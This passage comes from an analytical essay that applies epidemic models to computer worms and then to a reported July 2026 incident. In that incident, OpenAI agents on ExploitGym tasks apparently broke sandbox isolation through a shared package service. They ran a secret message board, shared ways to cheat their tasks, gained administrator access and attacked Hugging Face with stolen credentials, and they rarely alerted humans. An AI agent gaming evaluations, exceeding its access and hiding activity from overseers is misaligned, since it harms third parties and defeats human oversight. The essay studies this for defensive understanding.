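This gives a doubling time of just over four minutes. The packet rate is uncertain because congestion made the San Diego telescope miss some of the traffic. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, provide a check. Most of the worm's victims had addresses that it tried at the normal rate, and about a third of these were infected after 1,000 seconds. To grow from 160 machines after 30 seconds to a third of the population, the worm would have had to double about every three minutes.

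Kumar and colleagues also found a natural experiment on the contact rate. Because of a flaw in how it generated addresses, Witty tried about 10% of them twice as often as the rest and never tried another 10%. If the worm infects a third of machines at normal exposure, it should infect 56% at double exposure, because 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The observed share was about half.

The owners of the infected machines had been more careful than most, since they had installed security software. Nicholas Weaver and Dan Ellis (2004) report in *Analyzing the Attacker* that ISS released a corrected version of the software on 9 March, but its release notes did not mention a security flaw. The company eEye, which had found the flaw, published it on 18 March, and the worm appeared the next day. Owners had ten days to install the new version, but only one day after the flaw became public. In the model, early patching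 lowers the number of susceptible machines before the first infection, and Witty left owners hardly any time to do this.

### A start from 110 machines

Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. They calculated that a single copy had practically no chance of finding so many that quickly, and concluded that the attacker had started the worm from a prepared list of vulnerable machines or from machines already under the attacker's control.

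Starting a worm on many machines moves its growth curve earlier without making it steeper. Witty's start on 110 machines instead of one saved it 6.8 doublings, or 20 to 30 minutes at three to four minutes per doubling. Weaver and Ellis consider this head start almost unnecessary because the worm would have spread worldwide in under two hours without it. But during those early minutes, a response could still have protected nearly everyone.

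Researchers disagree about whether the attacker chose the 110 machines. Kumar and colleagues traced them to a US military site and found that they ran the complete worm, which they took as evidence of a prepared list. Errata Security (2014) instead attributes the early infections to chance. Some of the vulnerable products were network sensors, which inspect all traffic on a link, including packets addressed to other machines. A sensor that watches 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to receive a random packet as a computer with one address. On this account, random packets infected the sensors within seconds, and the worm then spread through ordinary computers at its normal speed. The observed curve would then be the sum of two S-shaped curves.

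Kumar and colleagues had considered this possibility and rejected it because many of the early machines had started scanning before the worm sent any packet to their block of 65,536 addresses. But Errata Security argues that the army managed its sensors from one block of addresses while the sensors watched traffic elsewhere. If so, the timing is only weak evidence against the possibility.

Errata Security also has direct evidence. Each infected machine padded its packets with leftover bytes from its own memory, and its victims passed some of those bytes on, so the padding can be used to trace lines of infection. A list of 110 machines should have produced about 110 different lines, but Errata Security found only two. This makes accidental infection of the sensors the more convincing explanation.

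Both explanations are relevant to agents. If many copies read the same harmful document, they can all become infected at once and then each spread the failure, which is a common-cause failure followed by contagion. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out by chance one time in four. An outbreak that starts with ten cases dies out about once in a million times, and it is also more than seven hours ahead of one that starts with a single case. The sensors resemble an AI monitor that reads the messages of a whole fleet. If the monitor has the same weakness as the agents it watches, it is likely to be among the first to fail.

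### A payload that destroyed its hosts too slowly

On each infected machine, Witty sent 20,000 packets, tried to overwrite a random piece of the hard disk, and repeated this until the machine crashed. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attributed mainly to the worm's destruction of them.

A worm that disables its hosts raises its own removal rate, γ. If half of Witty's hosts stopped within 12 hours, γ was about 0.06 per hour. With an infection rate K of 10 per hour, R0 was about 170, so the damage hardly affected the spread. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine took about six minutes to infect another. In that time it tried to write to a disk 18 times, but many attempts failed because Witty chose among eight possible disk numbers and most machines had only one or two disks.

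Similarly, a failure might eventually make an agent crash or use up its budget. This would limit an outbreak only if it usually happened before the agent had passed the failure on.

### How many doublings fit into 15 minutes

Suppose someone notices an outbreak and needs 15 minutes to understand and block it, which would be quick at night or on a weekend.

| | Code Red | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
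| Machines infected | About 360,000 | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Addresses tried per second by each infected machine | About 6 | About 4,000 | About 970 at the peak |
| Doubling time | 23 minutes | 6.2 to 8.5 seconds | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Doublings in 15 minutes | 0.65 | 106 to 145 | 4 to 5 |

In 15 minutes, Code Red would have grown by a factor of 1.6, so a response that took that long would have made little difference to its spread. Slammer could not have kept doubling for 15 minutes, because about 16 doublings are enough to get from one machine to 75,000, and at its early growth rate they take between 100 and 140 seconds. Witty would have grown 16- to 32-fold from a small start, but it began with 110 infected machines, so it would have started to run out of targets within the 15 minutes.

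The worms differ even more in how much time they leave before 1% of the vulnerable machines are infected. Starting from one machine, Code Red would take about four and a half hours to infect that many, and Slammer about a minute. Witty had almost reached 1% after ten seconds. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

While susceptible units are plentiful, an outbreak with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a response delay of D. In the example of 10,000 agents, where the number of infected agents doubles every 2.3 hours, that number grows by 8% during a 15-minute delay. If contacts and clean-up both ran ten times faster, it would roughly double during the same delay.

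## Conficker and WannaCry, which spread after the patch was out

Slammer and Witty left almost no time to respond once they started. Owners had weeks to install a patch before Conficker and WannaCry appeared, yet Conficker infected millions of machines and WannaCry hundreds of thousands.

Microsoft released the patch for the Windows flaw behind Conficker on 23 October 2008, ahead of its monthly schedule because attack code was already circulating. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, dates the worm's release to 21 November, 29 days later. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Microsoft patched the flaw it used on 14 March 2017. One month later, according to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers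 published hacking tools that included the attack code. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch.

### Why a month or two was not enough

The security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009, more than two months after the patch was released. For a worm that picks addresses at random, patching 70% of machines makes the doubling time about three times longer. But when the software is as common as Windows, the unpatched machines are still a huge number of targets.

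*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which Halstead and Righetti (2026) wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, collects measurements of how quickly users install patches. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users had installed a patch after 15 to 268 days, depending on the program, and 90% after 129 to 799 days. When Microsoft patched its Exchange mail server in 2021, owners responded faster, updating 80% of servers within 10 days and just over 92% within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti suspect that this was faster than usual because attackers were already exploiting the flaw. They guess that widely used software today takes between two weeks and three months to reach 90% coverage.

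Patching slowed even among owners of Exchange servers. If they had kept up the pace of the first ten days, about 2.5% of the servers would have been unpatched by day 23, but almost 8% still were. The most attentive owners patch first, so the remaining machines increasingly belong to people who patch late or never. A forecast based on the first week therefore underestimates how many machines stay vulnerable.

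Unsupported software accounted for few of the WannaCry infections. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a Kaspersky Lab study in which 98% of affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1% ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. The attack often just crashed XP machines. Nearly all the victims could have installed a patch that had been available for two months.

Many of these machines had nobody looking after them. Kryptos Logic, the security company that monitored WannaCry, found that small and medium-sized businesses often did not know they were infected. It also found that organisations kept setting up new computers from disk images made before the patch existed. A nearby infected machine could infect these computers before they installed their updates. The number of susceptible machines can rise again long after a patch comes out. The number of susceptible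 AI agents could also rise again if an operator fixes a weakness in running agents but starts new ones from an old template.

Unlicensed copies of Windows also left machines vulnerable. Microsoft offered them security updates, but the Rendon Group notes that some first needed a larger update that the owner had to install by hand, and that some owners avoided the update service altogether. Fear that a patch would break a working service is harder to measure, but it probably contributed to Slammer's spread, since the patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had caused trouble on some production systems.

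Conficker also switched off automatic updates and blocked access to security companies' websites, which protected it against patching and made the usual clean-up tools fail on infected computers. From late December 2008, a second version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. The patch closed neither route, so a patched computer could still catch the worm, and a cleaned one could catch it again from its owner's USB stick.

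### Registering Conficker's domains

Conficker turned its victims into a botnet, a network of infected machines that an attacker controls. Each day, every infected machine generated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block every name on the list, because the attacker needed to register only one to reach the machines.

Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names, so they could compute the names in advance. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes the response from the viewpoint of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. The security firm Support Intelligence began registering about 500 names a day at its own expense, enough to cover the lists of the first two versions. It pointed them at sinkholes, servers that receive and record traffic meant for an attacker. The firm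 asked ICANN for help on 28 January 2009, and within days the companies that run .com, .org and other top-level domains agreed to block the names themselves. This alliance became the Conficker Working Group. An earlier effort to register the names used by the Srizbi botnet had lasted about two weeks before the money ran out and the attackers regained control.

The sinkholes also helped measure the size of the outbreak. A network telescope has to wait for a random probe to hit it, but a Conficker machine normally contacted a sinkhole every day. A year after the worm appeared, the sinkholes were recording about six million addresses, which the Rendon Group estimates represented 5 to 13 million machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, put the number at about seven million in a snapshot from October 2009. The security company F-Secure had estimated 15 million at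 the peak, which others thought too high. The estimates vary widely because address counts are unreliable over long periods, as they were for Code Red.

Blocking the domains stopped the attacker from sending new instructions to most of the botnet, but the worm could still spread because infected machines did not need instructions to attack others. In the model, the contact rate, adoption probability, susceptible share and removal rate all stayed the same. Similarly, cutting agents off from whoever planted a harmful instruction might not stop them from passing it on to one another.

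Nor could the defenders use the domains to order the worm to remove itself. Conficker accepted only updates that carried the attacker's cryptographic signature.

The attacker responded with a version that generated far more domain names. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), it generated 50,000 a day across 110 top-level domains, starting on 1 April 2009. Each machine tried only 500 of them, so a single registered name would have reached about 1% of the machines per day. But machines infected with this version could also pass updates directly to each other, so reaching a few might have been enough.

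The working group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the names, and some refused to do so without a court order. The group blocked most of the names, but two small mistakes in March had already let the attacker update part of the botnet, nearly a million machines by the Rendon Group's count. In April the attacker used the new version to sell fake antivirus software. Piscitello concludes that blocking names doesn't scale, because an attacker can add names with almost no effort, while every additional registry adds another chance for error.

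The working group's members considered their greatest success to be keeping the attacker from taking control, and their greatest failure to be not getting infected machines cleaned.

### Clean-up at 37% a year

The sinkholes kept running for years, so researchers could measure the clean-up. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten analysed the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). The attackers had abandoned the botnet and the patch was old, so changes in the number of infections mainly reflected what owners and their internet providers did.

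Counting the addresses seen each week would have distorted the comparison between countries. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count would have exaggerated Germany's infections. Asghari and colleagues counted the different addresses seen each hour and averaged those counts. This captures only some of the infected machines, but the rate of decline comes out the same as long as that fraction stays constant. They divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers and discarded weeks in which sinkholes had failed. They compared 62 countries, leaving out India, where many customers share an address, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps of several months.

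For each country they fitted an S-shaped curve up to the peak and an exponential decline after it:

I(t) = H e^(−δ(t − t_p))

H is the height of the peak, t_p is its date and δ is the rate of decline. The researchers had tried the SIR model, but it assumes that no computer is infected twice, and in some countries very different parameter values fitted the data equally well. The simpler curve fitted closely in every country, with R² between 0.95 and 1.

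Conficker infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after defenders had taken over the worm's domains. The median decay rate δ was 0.009 per week, or 37% a year, so infections halved about every year and a half. They fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. DomainTools reports more than 700,000 infected addresses almost seven years after the worm appeared, about what the median rate predicts from a peak of seven million.

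The rate δ, at which the totals fell, must be somewhat lower than the model's removal rate γ, because some machines were still catching the worm. Much of the removal may have been people throwing out old computers. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect, so owners of infected machines seem to have replaced them later than other people replaced theirs.

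Several countries, including Germany, Australia, Japan and South Korea, ran national programmes to speed up the clean-up of infected machines. The programmes collected data on infections, had internet providers warn affected customers, and helped those customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the programmes worked against Conficker. Infections did not grow more slowly, peak lower or decline faster in countries with a programme, and a statistical test of the difference in decline gave a p-value of 0.54. Most infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, so the programmes were aimed at the right networks.

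This is weaker evidence against warning people than it may seem, because the test compared only a handful of programmes and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened. Providers elsewhere may have ignored the reports because the botnet was no longer under anyone's control. Two North American providers that warned their customers had comparatively few infections at the peak, though they said some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

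Differences between countries in software piracy and technological development explained much more, together accounting for 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy at the same level of development. This is a correlation, but it fits with owners of unlicensed copies avoiding updates. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates are among the strongest tools available.

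Machines left infected by a neutralised worm are still a risk, because whatever let the first worm in can let in another. About 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus infections, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Comparing addresses day by day, which reduces errors from machines changing address, gave an overlap of 6%.

### The accidental kill switch

One registered domain did far more against WannaCry than thousands had done against Conficker. WannaCry started spreading at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, ran a copy in a test environment and saw it try to contact a domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain about seven hours into the outbreak, which stopped most of the worm's spread. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, written as MalwareTech (2017), he describes the registration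 as routine, since he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to track botnets.

Whenever WannaCry started on a machine, it first tried to connect to this address. It shut down if it got an answer, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and attack other machines. Hutchins thinks this check was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Some test environments answer every web request, even those to addresses that do not exist, so an answer from an unregistered address would suggest that a researcher was watching. But every copy checked the same address, so once it was registered, new copies all over the world shut down as if they were in a test environment.

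Hutchins did not realise this at first, and a colleague told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. He ran the worm twice to check. It did nothing when it could reach the domain and encrypted his test files when it could not.

Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers so commonly register the domains malware contacts that someone was bound to register WannaCry's. It was luck that registering this domain made copies of the worm that could reach it shut down.

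In the model, the kill switch cut the adoption probability q. The worm could still break into an unpatched machine, but that machine did not go on to infect others, and nobody had to find, patch or disconnect it. This worked only where the machine could reach the kill-switch domain. Some firewalls blocked the connection, and some internet providers blacklisted the domain because they thought it was part of the attack.

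A rough calculation shows how many such exceptions there could be without the outbreak continuing to grow. Halstead and Righetti give WannaCry a doubling time of about 1.2 hours before the switch, and the worm was programmed to search for victims for 24 hours after starting. At that rate, one machine would infect about 14 others during its search. The outbreak would shrink only if the switch worked on more than about 93% of newly infected machines. The true threshold could be higher, because a restart began a new search, or lower, because alarmed owners turned machines off. Even if the outbreak shrank overall, the worm could keep spreading as before inside a network that blocked the address.

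The kill switch also had to stay online. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), written two weeks after the outbreak, describes repeated attempts to overwhelm the company's servers with traffic, including one by the Mirai botnet. If the servers had failed, new copies would have started encrypting and spreading again.

The switch protected only against versions that checked this address. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports a new version on 15 May with a different address, which Check Point registered as well. Such versions hardly spread, according to Kryptos Logic, but their makers could have removed the check. A failure among agents would have a comparable off switch only if every copy depended on something the operator controlled, such as a central server that runs the model.

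### Counting WannaCry's victims

Halstead and Righetti cite a figure of 230,000 WannaCry infections in the first seven or eight hours. The kill switch then also served as a sinkhole, and in two weeks it recorded about 727,000 addresses that Kryptos Logic considered genuine victims. The company estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the switch was activated and broke into another two to three million afterwards without encrypting them. It also says that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections", a figure that counts the same machines many times.

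These estimates involve a good deal of guesswork. Some addresses made tens of thousands of connections a day, which suggests that many machines shared them. To estimate the number of machines from the number of connections, Kryptos Logic had to assume how often people restart their computers and filter out the attacks on its own servers.

Kryptos Logic's year-end report, *WannaCry* (2017), puts the total at about 900 million connections, with the monthly number still rising. In July, one US cloud provider accounted for six million connections in two days. The connections came from both newly and repeatedly affected organisations, and most of the worst-affected ones stayed infected month after month. A few infections can keep the worm spreading indefinitely in a network of unpatched machines. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reports thousands of computers still affected more than two years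 after the outbreak.

### What the damage was and what it could have been

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost, so they made their own as part of a study of whether AI could make such worms more common. They started from NotPetya, a June 2017 worm that used the same Windows flaw to spread within networks. It targeted Ukraine but also crippled multinational companies, and it made the data on infected disks unrecoverable.

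Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in losses. They rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. The true figure could be lower, because rivals may have gained some of the lost sales, or higher, because the study leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A second method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the damage in Ukraine, gives only $2.6 billion.

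They estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. For the upper figure, they assume that each of the 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, although WannaCry did less harm to each machine. For the lower figure, they scale up an estimate of £6 million for English hospitals, and they have little confidence in it. In a footnote, they scale costs from the English health service another way and get $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

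They also ask how bad a worst-case version of either worm would have been in 2017, and arrive at roughly $100 billion by comparing four methods:

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours, with no machines patched | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores saturation and any response by defenders |
| The whole world loses 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Rests on a claim that nobody can verify |
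| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Lloyd's insurance scenarios for a ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion | Assumes that the worm arrives by email |

The third result appears to contain an error, since 5% of two billion computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion, but this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

A more serious problem with the first method is that the worm probably didn't grow at a constant rate. At a doubling time of 1.2 hours, infections would have multiplied by only 57 in seven hours, so the worm would have had to start on about 4,000 machines to reach 230,000. More likely, it grew faster at first and was already slowing down when Hutchins registered the domain, in which case assuming further growth at the same rate is too pessimistic. On the other hand, many owners had patched, and without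 any patches the worm would have found victims faster than the 1.2-hour doubling time suggests.

The $100 billion figure is for a worst case in which WannaCry had no kill switch and no patch existed either. Halstead and Righetti infer from Kryptos Logic's figures that removing the kill switch alone could have made infections 50 to 200 times higher. That seems too high as a central estimate, because the 14 to 16 million prevented infections count some machines more than once. A better starting point is the two to three million machines that the worm entered after the switch was activated, about ten times the number infected before. If costs rose in proportion, the damage would have been very roughly $10 billion to $50 billion. Without the switch, those machines could have infected others, so the number of victims could have been larger. But costs would probably have risen more slowly than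 infections, since a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work.

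## The OpenAI agents that joined a shared message board in July 2026

In July 2026, a failure spread among copies of AI models on a scale comparable to a worm outbreak. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

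Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the episode from the agents' own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, from which they all installed software packages. Artifactory did not separate its users, so an agent could leave text there that any other agent could read, and the message board consisted of such text.

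Agents used the message board to exchange ways of cheating on their tasks, then tools and stolen credentials. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit these flags because they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, and this assumption spread through the board. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and the computed flags would have earned full marks.

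### What the investigators could count

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1.2 million board entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found the agent behind 99 of them. Because many transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the data cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

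The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but a few were wrong by hours.

The investigators could not read all the text themselves in their six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. These problems are less likely to have affected the headline counts than the accounts of why agents acted as they did.

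OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it withheld some figures on how many agents it had launched and how long they could run. Outsiders modeling the spread therefore know how many agents used the board but not how many could have used it.

### Which agents were susceptible

About 95% of the attacking agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things.

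GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that mention the main board, or 10%. If 5% of the 700 attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 60% of the research model's agents. Training may explain the difference, but the two groups may also have had different tasks and time limits. Running two models did not stop the spread, because agents of both models used the same board and stolen credentials.

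Most agents never used the board, although they had the same weights as the agents that did. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part. The agents that took part usually had a task they could not complete as intended. For example, the agent that started the main board had to exploit a flaw whose output the target program discarded, so the flaw could not reveal the flag.

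ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw, though OpenAI had not planned to set impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Part of this gap arises because agents stop once they solve their tasks, so those with impossible tasks search for longer and eventually look through whatever services they can reach. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent. But having an impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI assigned tasks evenly, at least 4,400 agents had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, and at most about a quarter of those agents used the board.

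In the basic model, the susceptible share s describes a weakness in the software. Here, s also depended on the tasks. OpenAI could have lowered s without changing the models by removing the 198 unsolved tasks.

### Fifty-three agents in three hours

The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues give two early counts of the agents that had posted there, and a total for the whole period:

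| Time since the first message | Agents | Messages, without files | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 | 31 minutes |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 | 5.8 hours |
| About 5 days | About 1,200 | About 63,000 | About 29 hours |

The last row may include agents that read the board without posting. It also covers a larger population, because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July and many of them joined. The 29 hours therefore mostly reflect OpenAI's launch schedule.

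The board's first doubling time is close to Code Red's 23 to 26 minutes, but Code Red kept doubling at that rate for hours. The board's growth slowed after its first few dozen agents.

The susceptible-infected model can reproduce the early counts. A curve that starts with one agent and passes through 53 and 76 has β = 1.7 per hour and N = 76, which means that the board had reached practically every susceptible agent by the sixth hour. A different model fits equally well. Suppose that 94 susceptible agents were running and each had the same chance of finding the board in any hour, however many others were already there. The number of users is then:

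I(t) = 94(1 − e^(−0.28t))

Each model has two adjustable numbers and only two counts to match, so a perfect fit is not evidence for either model. The models differ most near the start. After one hour, the susceptible-infected model predicts about 5 agents and the alternative about 23. The published counts do not include that hour, so the choice between the models has to be based on how agents found the board.

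### A shared reservoir

A worm spreads when an infected machine contacts a healthy one, but on 8 July no agent could contact another directly. An agent that looked through the shared service found all the messages at once, including those from agents that had already stopped. Whether it found them depended much more on its own search than on how many agents were posting at the time.

Epidemiologists use models with a reservoir for diseases such as cholera, which people can catch from water that others have contaminated. In a version for agents, S is the number of susceptible agents running, I is the number using the board and B is the number of messages on it:

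dS/dt = Λ(t) − h(B)S

dI/dt = h(B)S − γI

dB/dt = wI − δB

h(B) = aq · B/(B + κ)

The operator launches Λ(t) susceptible agents per hour. Each agent searches the shared service a times per hour. Each time it notices the messages, it adopts the failure with probability q. Each infected agent writes w messages per hour, and a fraction δ of all messages disappears per hour. κ is the number of messages at which agents notice them in half of all searches. For simplicity, the equations leave out susceptible agents that finish before they find the board.

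While the board is still nearly empty, the reproduction number is:

R0 = (w/γ) × (1/δ) × (aqS/κ)

These factors are the number of messages one agent writes before it stops, the average time a message stays up, and the number of new infections each message causes per hour. If nobody deletes anything, the deletion rate δ is zero and R0 has no upper limit, because any message will eventually reach someone as long as susceptible agents keep arriving. The real situation was close to this. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed.

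Once the board holds many more than κ messages, h is aq, and new infections no longer depend on I. Stopping half of the infected agents would then not protect the next batch. With aq = 0.28 per hour, the rate in the fitted curve, 90% of the susceptible agents in a new batch would find the board within about eight hours. That rate comes from two counts on a single night, so it is only an illustration.

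Later events also favour the reservoir explanation. New batches of agents joined a board that was already days old. After 13 July, more agents found it and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had devised. Agents running a different internal model also needed no contact with a live source. OpenAI reports that on 19 July they found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

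By the evening of 9 July, the message board had become so full that a list of its top-level entries took up 14 megabytes, and some agents began to create separate mailboxes to avoid the list. Agents' traffic had already made the service unavailable once, on 4 July, much as the Slammer worm's packets had overwhelmed networks.

### From the board to the attack

A second behavior, joining the attack, spread among agents that were already on the board. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the same agent read files from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it on the board.

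Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part when the method appeared, and the share then rose to over 90%. Participation climbed steeply from about 06:00, and about 100 agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00, the busiest hour. By 16:00, most of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

In the susceptible-infected model, the odds that a unit is infected grow exponentially. Here the odds rose 36-fold, from 1:4 to 9:1. If the share reached 90% by 16:00, the odds doubled about every 2.2 hours.

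Agents could join without being recruited by another agent. An automated review of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that only 25 were responding to a direct assignment or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it. The investigators had no time to check the review's labels, but if they are roughly right, most agents read the same news and drew the same conclusion. After the credentials had been on the board for 19 hours, no more than a fifth of the group had joined. The share jumped once an agent showed that the method worked. The contact rate had hardly changed by then, so the adoption probability must have risen.

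The 90% figure probably overstates how readily a typical agent would have joined. It covers agents that had kept running for a long time, and it counts even brief participation. Only about 58% of all board users took part in the attack, but that figure includes agents that had stopped before it began.

Hardly any agent that came across the failure resisted it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely kept them from joining. The investigators describe one agent that refused altogether. They found three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

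### What each intervention changed

There was an earlier message board in May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the shared service asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around 26 May.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, so the removal rate stayed at zero. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought the service down.

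While repairing the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. On 5 July they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and on 6 July they started a new, empty copy. They also blocked the route through which agents had gained administrator rights. In the reservoir model, these steps set B to zero. But OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July with the impossible tasks still in place, and agents could still write to a service they all shared. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the message board mattered.

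The earliest runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages again through a different feature of the same service. The agent that started the main board at about 23:00 did not know about the earlier one, so at least two agents had invented a message board independently in just over a day. The earlier messages were gone and the behaviour started afresh, unlike Code Red, which came back on 1 August from copies that had survived.

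At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They came from two batches with different start times, and they had not mentioned an approaching limit in their messages. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but neither report identifies it. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues classed as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning.

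This was the closest thing to an experiment on removing agents. Activity on the board fell sharply, but 23 hours later the remaining agents, which still had the shared tools and credentials, were copying private source code from Hugging Face. By 13 July, a different agent had become an important coordinator. In a network where agents pass messages only to their neighbours, losing the best-connected agents could have stopped messages from reaching the rest, but here the lost agents' work stayed on the board for others to pick up.

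Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July by revoking the stolen credentials and having the agents' outside staging machine closed. This ended the attack on Hugging Face but left the message board in place. One agent posted that a credential had stopped working. On the same day, other agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service.

OpenAI did not connect any of this with its own agents until after a new alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. About 75 agents had joined the main board in the same length of time on the night of 8 July, when it was new. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. This response, which began 22 days after the alert of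 27 June, was the first to remove the infected agents, the messages and the supply of susceptible agents together.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and it estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the first breach at Hugging Face. The alert would have come early on 10 July at the latest, before most of the new batches had joined. However, OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what had happened, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. The company has also worked on tools for halting evaluations quickly.

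### Could the habit have travelled through training?

The wipe of 6 July removed the messages but not anything the models had learned. OpenAI states that it trained the agents behind the new board while the earlier board existed. Board use could therefore spread through training, which no computer worm can do. When an agent in training uses a board to get an answer and earns a reward for it, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to strengthen the rewarded behaviour. Every later copy then starts out more inclined to do the same.

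Transmission through training would be slow but very broad. A message can infect another agent within minutes, whereas a lesson from training has to wait until developers train and launch the next version. It then reaches all copies of that version at once and, in the reservoir model, would raise a and q for all of them.

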